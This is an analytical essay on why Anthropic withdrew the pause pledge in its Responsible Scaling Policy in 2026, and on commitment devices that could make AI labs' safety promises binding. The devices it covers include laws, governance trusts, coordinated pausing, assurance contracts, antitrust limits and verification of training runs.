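In February 2026, with no law to bind its rivals, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It blamed "a collective action problem", in which a company's caution puts it at a disadvantage but the benefit depends on every company being cautious. Because Anthropic has published every version of its policy, outsiders can compare this explanation with the company's record.

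### How the pledge changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of 19 September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei compared them to the biosafety levels for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could help an unskilled person make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined. Its central promise, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, covered the case where its models outgrew its safeguards: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

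The pledge always had an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company broadened the exception, which made the pledge depend on what rivals did, though many readers did not notice. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to admit the overall risk and press the US government to act.

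Distrust of other companies cannot explain two changes Anthropic made in 2025. In March, it dropped a promise to work out the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. In May, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, it decided that ASL-3 security need not withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that so few employees could carry out such a theft that they barely affected the risk.

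Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved its most demanding safeguards to the industry recommendations. Existing protections stayed in place. GovAI points out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and promises more only if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because the old policy required a pause in that case and the new one lets the company continue.

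### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous test results, an anti-regulatory political climate, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone.

Anthropic had expected a model to cross a danger threshold clearly enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, and it could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic would have had this problem even if its rivals had kept all their promises.

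The political climate is an explanation closer to distrust, because Anthropic had hoped that governments would act and no longer expected them to soon. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely, and that the new version mainly corrected design flaws. He had been pushing for it since February 2025.

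As an example of a safeguard no company could achieve alone, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND considered this "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies, which a trustworthy rival could not provide. But Karnofsky saw no way to reach such high security in the time available without a pause, or something close to one, that might last years. A developer would give up far more by pausing that long if its competitors kept going. Trust would also make the task smaller, because under the industry recommendations in version 3.0, developers in a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

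Karnofsky also gave a reason involving Anthropic's own staff. If they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down, so they felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He did not think they had judged unreasonably, but he wanted to remove the pressure. A company with no rivals could have the same problem, although a pause would harm it less.

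Anthropic discussed rivals most directly in the policy document, where it described the danger of pausing while careless developers carried on. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast, whereas the children in Kidd's experiment were reacting to promises that someone had just broken. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same forecast when he said that promising to stop alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

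Karnofsky was more pessimistic, and rejected both "coordination problem" and "prisoner's dilemma" as descriptions of the race, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. These companies have never offered to slow down and do not want to. If he is right about them, Anthropic has good reason to doubt that everyone will hold back, but more believable promises would not solve the problem, because these companies would not make any. He conceded that slowing down might be a good idea if Anthropic could be sure that the rest of the industry would do the same.

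### The promises that replaced it

Anthropic replaced the pause pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over the work of a leading research team or dramatically speed it up.

| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
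| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A close competitor with weak or unknown protections | No delay |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more, but it does not promise to delay a model while doing so.

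To apply the promise about being in the lead, Anthropic would need to know what its competitors have built but not released. Published test scores or chip counts would not be enough. The company does not define "soon" or "clear evidence", and it judges for itself when it has lost its lead.

The promise to match careful competitors is harder to trigger because it requires strong evidence about all of them. Suppose Anthropic has four such competitors and thinks each is 80% likely to have strong protections. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four do is only 41%. Even at 95% each, it is 81%, which Anthropic may or may not consider strong evidence. A single secretive or careless company would release Anthropic from the promise. Reports by outside reviewers with access to unpublished information would help most. Karnofsky wrote that if Anthropic found strong assurance against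 catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour, it would probably publish the evidence or offer it privately to the relevant parties. If its competitors did the same, the promise could take effect.

Anthropic has also changed what "highly capable" means. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one. By July, under version 3.4, a model qualified if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly included automated research. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, for example, it would have to grow about 81-fold to meet the second test. Steady progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic explained that it wants to catch the start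 of runaway self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define. Its models could therefore do a great deal of its research before either promise to delay took effect.

In April the company added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This does not bind Anthropic, which can consider a pause and decide against it. Karnofsky described the promises about competitors as a signal of intentions, and thought solving a coordination problem would require a different mechanism.

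Outsiders may learn more from the Risk Reports that version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish regularly, because the company must put in writing when other developers' carelessness is its reason for taking a risk. If Anthropic considers the danger from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, the report must compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

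### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz considers the rewrite a broken promise that will make coordination harder among labs and between labs and governments. He accepts that Anthropic reserved the right to change its policy. But people had relied on the pledge, and employees had encouraged them to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied, "it seems clear that you just haven't read Anthropic's RSP".

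Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the policy drew its lines and never claimed that they would not move. He also says he always made clear that the plan depended on governments turning such policies into regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely. Habryka answers that a company has not committed to a pause if it can change the commitment whenever the pause looks like a bad idea. If the pledge depended on other companies, Anthropic could have said so from the start.

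Habryka's point bears on motive as well as honesty. A lab willing to slow down only if others did too has good reason to say so at the start, because the offer gives rivals a reason to join. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument. In 2023 Anthropic instead made a pledge that sounded unconditional, hoping that other companies would copy it and governments would follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the format within months, so Anthropic was disappointed less by rivals' record on publishing safety policies than by how little they seemed willing to give up.

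Some of Anthropic's staff accept part of the criticism. Drake Thomas, an employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks version 3.0 is a better policy but felt something like grief for the spirit of the original. He says that he and many colleagues presented the commitments as much firmer than they were, and calls this poor judgement. Chris Painter of METR worries instead that, without fixed thresholds at which development must stop, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

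Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought that if it kept the pledge, it would either honour it and fall behind, or use the exception and be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic retreat from the pledge openly and report more fully. They also warned that other companies might cite Anthropic when weakening their own promises, but not publish any more about their risks.

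Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change early was better than breaking the pledge later. The two sides disagree less about whether Anthropic should have kept an unworkable promise than about how much to trust its next one. Mowshowitz thinks the company should now speak of intentions instead of commitments. Karnofsky objects that if people treat every loosened promise as a betrayal, companies will be afraid to correct bad ones. Both can be right, because a correction can improve a policy and still give a rival good reason to trust the company less.

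### Other reasons a company might not pause

Distrust is only one explanation for Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge. Each explanation below implies that something different would make the company hold back, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What would make the company hold back |
|---|---|
| Distrust of rivals | Good evidence that rivals are holding back too |
| The size of the prize | A smaller prize, whatever rivals promise |
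| Fear of falling behind | A safe lead |
| Doubt about the danger | Evidence that the danger is real |
| Belief in its own leadership | A safe lead, or a leader it considers equally careful |
| Commercial interest | Customers, investors or laws that make caution pay |

### A prize too large for trust to matter

If the first company to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, a believable promise from a rival may only make it more tempting to race. In the assurance game with a trust threshold of two thirds, a lab that cut safety while its rival did not scored 3, and both scored 4 if neither cut. If the prize for getting ahead raises that 3 to 3.5, the lab needs to be 80% sure that its rival won't cut safety before it will hold back. At 4 it needs to be certain, and above 4 no amount of trust is enough. A company that would at first hold back if it trusted its rival can therefore lose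 interest in building that trust as the prize grows.

On this explanation, Anthropic would carry on even with good evidence that its rivals had stopped. It has never had such evidence, so nobody can test this directly. The closest case is from 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei told CFR that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He believed the delay had real commercial consequences. No rival had promised anything, but none had released a hugely popular chatbot yet, so Anthropic had less reason to fear that waiting would leave it behind.

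The episode is weak evidence against the idea that Anthropic always puts winning first. In 2022 nobody knew how valuable a chatbot would be, and the account comes from Amodei, who was answering a question about whether the company's talk of its mission was just marketing. More recently, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model. This is evidence of the same kind, but the delay is too short to show what Anthropic would do if waiting might mean losing to a competitor.

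### Fear of falling behind

A lab that stops may lose its best researchers and its customers, and with them any influence over how the technology develops. Kaplan argued that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would most likely "lose relevance as an innovator". This concern differs from distrust because a lab can fear losing ground even to a perfectly careful rival. A trailing lab could also object to a pause that every lab honored, because the pause would keep it behind.

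If the explanation is right, a lab should be more willing to make sacrifices when it is ahead. Anthropic's timing does not fit this well, because it made its pledge in 2023, before it had reached the front of the race, and withdrew it in 2026, when Mowshowitz thought it was arguably in the lead. The racing experiment also provided little evidence that falling behind makes players reckless. But a narrow lead is easy to lose, and Karnofsky was worried about companies just behind the leaders, so the timing rules out only the simplest version of the explanation.

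Anthropic's new promises, as written, also fit distrust better than fear of falling behind. If Anthropic loses its lead to competitors that are all demonstrably careful, it must match their protections before continuing development, even if that leaves it further behind. A company that cared only about its position would have no reason to keep such a promise. If Anthropic delayed a model for this reason while trailing, that would be strong evidence against fear of falling behind as the explanation.

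### Doubt about the danger

A company that doubts the danger needs more trust in its rivals before it will hold back. The lab that valued joint restraint at twenty times its own sacrifice needed only 5% trust in its rivals. If it thinks there is just a 10% chance that the danger is real, joint restraint is worth twice the sacrifice on average, and the lab needs 50% trust. If it puts the chance below 5%, it will not hold back at any level of trust.

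Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not think catastrophic risk from current AI systems was high. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk they were designed for was high. If this is why the company would not promise to pause, new evidence of danger should change its behaviour even when its rivals do nothing.

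The record on ASL-3 shows that doubt about whether a model is dangerous does not by itself make Anthropic abandon precautions. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger, and it kept them regardless of what other companies did. It described their cost as reasonable. Doubt may count for more when the precaution is a halt to training. Even so, it is an odd reason to withdraw a promise about future models, since Karnofsky reported that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. But he also expected a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous, and he feared that a pause during that period would look like crying wolf.

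### Belief in its own leadership

Some people at a careful lab may think the world is safer if they win. In his November essay, Amodei argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If so, a careful company that drops out leaves those choices to others. Karnofsky added that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, since nobody can accuse it of trying to escape defeat. Mowshowitz quotes the safety researcher davidad, who went further and wrote that racing had become the right move in 2026, both for profit and for the good of most people alive.

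This view involves some distrust, since it assumes the other likely winners would be less careful. But if a rival proves to be just as careful, a company held back only by distrust should be willing to let that rival go first, while one that believes in its own leadership will find reasons to stay ahead.

None of Anthropic's promises about competitors covers this case. The company promises to match a careful rival's protections, but once it has done so it may race as hard as it likes. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with such a rival and assist it was much closer to what we would expect if distrust were the only explanation. Amodei has said he is confident he could work things out with Hassabis, which suggests that he does not regard every rival as dangerous. He also wants to keep a large American lead over China, which suggests that believable promises might not satisfy him when he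 does regard a rival as dangerous. This explanation therefore fits Anthropic's record fairly well, but it is difficult to separate from distrust because the company has rarely said which rivals it considers careful enough.

### Distrust as an excuse

A cynic would say that Anthropic benefited from the pledge and dropped it before it required any sacrifice. The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Anthropic and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader pointed out that Amodei was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and that Karnofsky stood to gain through his wife. Blaming rivals is also easy, and the excuse will always be available because some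 rival will always be less careful.

If commercial interest is the real motive, we would expect a company to break burdensome promises whether or not keeping them depends on anyone else. Some of Anthropic's history fits this. Defending its models against sophisticated insiders would have been difficult and slow, and the company removed that requirement without mentioning competitors. Several critics also say that employees once told them Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. Nobody has produced a published promise to that effect, so this is weaker evidence than the text of the policy.

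Other failures reveal little about motive. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed one set of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged these lapses to pose minimal risk. They look like ordinary carelessness, since rivals had nothing to do with them and fixing them would have cost so little that greed is a poor explanation too.

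A purely commercial company should also keep promises that require little sacrifice. One of the goals that replaced Anthropic's hard commitments was to build an in-house method of finding ways around its safeguards that worked at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. The work was useful, but it did not require Anthropic to delay a model, so a purely commercial company might also have done it.

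GovAI suggested promises that Anthropic could have made in February without relying on anyone else, such as a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals. Anthropic could keep these promises while its rivals raced, and they would cost far less than a pause. Distrust does not explain why Anthropic did not make them. Karnofsky's general dislike of rigid commitments might, and so might an unwillingness to tie up money.

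The cynical account does not easily explain the sacrifices Anthropic has made. The company gave up a Pentagon contract to keep its limits on military use. It also announced its retreat from the pause pledge before any model had made that decision necessary, and so faced criticism early. It could have benefited from the pledge's reputation for longer and used the exception at the last moment. The recent delay to its next model is less useful as evidence, because Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. If investors reward caution, commercial interest could also explain the delay.

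Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. GovAI argued in March that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should have pushed harder for strong rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the company's leaked draft bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. If distrust were the only obstacle to a pause, Anthropic would have asked for stronger rules. But a company that cared only about profit would probably not have supported the state transparency laws or told Congress that the government should be able to block a dangerous model.

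## Ways to make a promise costly to break

Anthropic could withdraw its pause pledge because nobody outside the company could enforce it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why someone might want to give up the freedom to break a promise. He imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to free his victim. The victim promises not to talk to the police, but both men know that he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper if he has nothing to confess. The kidnapper could then reveal the crime if the victim went to the police, so he can believe the promise and let the victim go.

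Schelling observed that companies benefit from the right to be sued, because nobody would lend money to a company that they could not take to court. An AI developer may likewise gain from facing a penalty for breaking its promise to slow down, if the penalty leads its rivals to slow down too.

### Five kinds of device

Commitment devices work in five main ways, and real arrangements often combine several.

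| How the device works | Example | Who must enforce it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the option | A lab leases out the chips it would need for a large training run | Nobody, while the lease lasts | The lab finds other chips |
| Adds a penalty | A lab pays a fine if it breaks its own safety framework | A court, a regulator or the other parties | The fine is too small, or nobody can prove the breach |
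| Gives the decision to someone else | An outside auditor decides when a model is safe to release | Whoever protects the auditor's independence | The lab replaces, misleads or wins over the auditor |
| Makes the promise conditional on others | A lab pauses only if its rivals sign the same agreement | The other parties or a court | One refusal releases everyone |
| Makes breaches visible | Inspectors visit data centres | Inspectors, and someone willing to act on what they find | The lab works in secret elsewhere, or nobody acts |

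Selling a fine-meshed fishing net removes the option of using it, but AI developers can rarely remove an option so completely. A developer that gave up its chips could usually rent or buy more. A measure that did remove the option would also stop a lab from correcting a bad commitment, which was Karnofsky's objection to rigid pledges. Most proposals for AI therefore rely on penalties, outside decision-makers and conditions.

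### How large a penalty has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma between two labs, a lab scored 5 by cutting safety while its rival kept it up, and 3 if both kept it up. To remove the temptation to cut safety, a penalty must lower the lab's score by at least 2 on average. If the lab has only a one-in-four chance of being caught and punished, the penalty must be at least 8. Then the lab keeps up its safety work even if it doesn't trust its rival at all.

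Many agreements, however, release one party when the other breaks its promise. Suppose the expected penalty is 3 but applies only if the rival has kept its promise. Cutting safety is then worth 2 if the rival keeps its promise and 1 if it doesn't, while keeping up safety work is still worth 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. These payoffs make an assurance game, in which the lab should keep its promise if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. A penalty can therefore make trust useful where it was useless before.

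### A model of developers who pay to join an agreement

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a safety agreement to the short race from *To regulate or not*. In that race, unsafe developers move towards the prize 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but may lose everything. Before the race starts, each of two developers can offer to be safe in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and signing lowers a developer's payoff by a fixed amount per round because it means giving up other choices.

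As punishment, a signatory that acts unsafely loses some of its speed in the following rounds. A rival that punishes it also loses some speed, but an outside institution, such as the European Union, can punish it without slowing anyone else. Developers that never signed face no punishment for acting unsafely.

The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | If both developers sign | If they have no agreement |
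|---|---|---|
| Sign and punish | Is safe, and punishes a cheat | Is unsafe |
| Sign but never punish | Is safe | Is unsafe |
| Sign and cheat | Is unsafe | Is unsafe |
| Refuse but be safe | (never signs) | Is safe |
| Refuse and be unsafe | (never signs) | Is unsafe |

In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it. By the model's formulas, two developers that sign and keep their word each earn 51 per round, before the cost of signing. Two unsafe developers each expect to earn 77 per round, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster. If the risk of disaster is 20%, they each expect about 62, so neither has a reason to sign. If the risk is 60%, they each expect about 31, so both do better by signing unless signing costs each of them more than about 20 per round.

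At a risk of 60%, a developer that signs a commitment and then cheats by racing against an honest partner has an expected payoff of about 61 if nobody punishes it. If an institution cuts the cheater's speed by a third, it can only tie with its partner, and its expected payoff falls to about 21.

Punishment by a rival works well only if the punisher loses little speed itself. An honest developer that slows from 1 to 0.7 in order to slow the cheat from 1.5 to 0.5 still wins. If it has to give up all its speed to slow the cheat by the same amount, it stops and the cheat gets the prize. Han and colleagues found that some cheats can survive when punishment is this inefficient.

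Signatories race whenever a rival refuses to sign, so a developer cannot exploit careful rivals by refusing. This gives each developer a reason to sign if the danger is serious.

The researchers compared these agreements with blanket regulation, which punishes all unsafe development whether or not the developer promised anything. The better choice depends on the risk of disaster, with the same thresholds as in the original race:

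- Below about 33%, where taking risks pays both developers more, strong blanket punishment stops them, while a voluntary agreement lets them decline, so agreements do better.
- Between about 33% and 78%, agreements produce more safety than punishment alone when punishment is weak or expensive, mainly towards the lower end of the range.
- Above about 78%, developers mostly choose safety under either system.

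Another advantage of agreements in the model is that a regulator does not need to know the risk in advance, because developers sign when the danger makes signing worthwhile. But like the original race model, this one leaves out harm to the public, so blanket regulation may still be right to stop a gamble that suits both companies.

The model also assumes that a signatory discovers cheating after one round and that each developer has only one rival. With five labs, a single refusal would be enough to make a signatory race if it races whenever any rival refuses. The companies that Karnofsky expected to exploit a pause would probably refuse.

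### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

Safety frameworks began as promises that companies could break without paying a fine. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also bans materially misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, and it protects employees who report serious dangers.

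The maximum fine is small for such companies. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. If a few weeks' lead is worth far more than that, the fine will not stop a determined company from breaking its framework, though it might also lose customers and staff after a public court case.

SB 53 also leaves companies free to weaken their frameworks. A company that makes a significant change has 30 days to publish the new version and explain it. It could therefore replace a pause pledge with a weaker commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law. SB 53 gives rivals some protection against secret breaches and notice that a company has weakened its promise, but no guarantee that the promise will last.

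New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements that begin in January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban and the higher fines out of the bill before she signed it, so the final law mostly holds companies to their own statements.

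The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Companies can voluntarily sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories that build the most capable models must write a safety framework, follow it and tell the EU's AI Office about changes. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $30 billion in revenue, 3% would be $900 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

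Companies that do not sign the EU's code of practice must still obey the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Office is therefore better able than California to make a company regret a breach. But it must judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, and its power to impose fines is still new.

### Handing the decision to someone else

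A company can also give some of its power to people who gain less from racing. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose. The trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and Anthropic designed the trust so that the trustees would not profit from the company's success. In principle, a board that answers to them could accept a loss that ordinary shareholders would reject.

But the trustees are free to agree with the company's managers. The trust already existed when Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge, and it did not prevent the change. The trustees may have judged that the pledge was a mistake, and making such judgements is their job. Their discretion gives little assurance to a rival hoping for a fixed promise. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

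Formal control can fail, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of its nonprofit parent used its clear legal authority to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was chief executive again within five days. A board cannot make a believable promise to stop a profitable model if the staff and investors it oversees can force it to back down.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and received a stake of about 26%. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and directors must put the company's mission ahead of profit when they decide safety questions. These terms give the attorney general grounds to intervene if the company breaks them. However, all but one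 of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began.

The restructuring also removed a limit on investors' profits. OpenAI had capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The cap was high, but it made an enormous victory less valuable to investors and so gave them less reason to race. The foundation now gains from such a victory as one shareholder among others.

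Several labs could instead give power to one body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to launch the authority by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support within the administration.

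Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed creating a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private body, but federal law requires most brokerage firms to join, and a government agency supervises it. It can fine firms or expel them, and an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. The three AI companies have not said what their body could do to a lab that broke the rules or left. Meta may never join, since its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

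An authority without enforcement powers could do little more than publicise failures. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants companies to be required to fix the faults testers find.

### An agreement to pause together

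*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer finds dangerous abilities in a model, all developers should pause similar work. Each developer would test its frontier models for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it and tell the other developers. All of them would then pause work on similar models, limit access to those already in use, and stop publishing related research. Work would resume only after the developer had investigated the problem and the models had met a safety threshold.

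The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause:

- **Public pressure.** Developers publish their test results and decide for themselves whether to pause. Nobody can make them.
- **A contract between developers.** Each can claim a penalty from another that breaks the agreement. A rich company might simply pay.
- **A shared auditor.** One organisation tests every lab's models, notifies the others when a model fails, and decides when work can resume. Developers must trust it with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars.
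- **A law.** A regulator orders the pause and can fine a developer that ignores it.

Alaga and Schuett considered the shared auditor especially promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone and developers might realistically accept it. They did not settle how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, which is the most difficult detail. They also warned that if each lab chose its own auditor, a lab that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

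In a survey of 51 experts cited in the proposal, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous abilities. However, each expert could have had a different idea of what counts as "sufficiently dangerous". Anthropic's experience with ambiguous biological tests suggests that labs would argue over the threshold when they needed to pause.

### Contracts that wait for enough signatures

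No lab wants to be the first to sign an agreement to slow down if the others might not follow. An assurance contract solves this problem by binding nobody until enough parties have signed. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, since backers pay only if a project reaches its target.

In the assurance game with a trust threshold of two thirds, each lab scores 4 if both keep up safety work and 2 if both cut it. Suppose both will cut it unless they have a contract. A lab that signs scores 4 if its rival also signs and 2 if the rival doesn't, while a lab that refuses always scores 2. A lab should therefore sign if it sees any chance that its rival will. The contract also helps in the prisoner's dilemma, but only if a penalty keeps the signatories from cheating.

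Deciding how many signatures are enough is harder with more than two labs. If five labs are each 90% likely to sign, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is only 59%. Requiring only four signatures raises the chance of success to 92%, but a lab that didn't sign could then race while the others held back. Each lab would like to be the one that doesn't sign, which makes all of them less likely to sign.

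International treaties show both approaches. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. Several, including the United States and China, still had not ratified it in 2025, so each has in effect had a veto for decades. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed ratification by only 11 countries, as long as they accounted for two thirds of world consumption, and it took effect within two years. Its members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

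An AI agreement could similarly take effect once its signatories controlled a large share of the world's advanced chips. It would still need some penalty for outsiders, such as having cloud companies refuse to rent chips to them. But companies that agree to cut off a competitor's supplies risk being sued.

### When a promise between rivals is illegal

A lab can slow down on its own, but an agreement with its rivals to slow down may break American antitrust law. The more clearly the agreement binds the labs, the more they look like a cartel.

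On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of those subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Making a promise public helps rivals check it, but also makes it easier for plaintiffs to quote. Executives can respond to one another's essays without making an agreement, so the plaintiffs will have to show that these executives did more than that.

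Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning that it suspected the labs of trying to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics of large technology companies agreed with him, and Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

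Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the government. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts beside their answers, so this is only a rough guide to opinion. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that the National Society of Professional Engineers lost. The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

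That precedent is bad for an agreement to delay models, but much safety work does not restrict competition in this way. Labs can share warnings about dangerous flaws or develop common tests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives them more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Alaga and Schuett hoped that labs could avoid antitrust problems by each signing a separate contract with an outside body, but this may not be enough. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a conspiracy to raise e-book prices, even though each of the five publishers had signed its own contract with Apple. A pause would be much safer legally if a regulator ordered it, because the labs would be following a government order instead of an agreement among themselves.

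### Checking that a slowdown is real

Even a legal agreement with heavy penalties is useless if nobody can detect a breach. Some evidence of frontier training is hard to hide, because training takes many thousands of specialised chips. Together they use as much electricity as a town, and their manufacturer knows who bought them. But labs use the same kinds of chips to run models for customers, so an observer cannot tell from a building's electricity use whether a lab is training a forbidden model.

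In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check developers' training runs. Chips would occasionally save a small record of the model they were training. The developer would log its training runs, and inspectors would test whether the records on a random sample of chips matched the log. If a secret run used 5% of a company's chips and each of those held a record of it, inspectors who sampled 60 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

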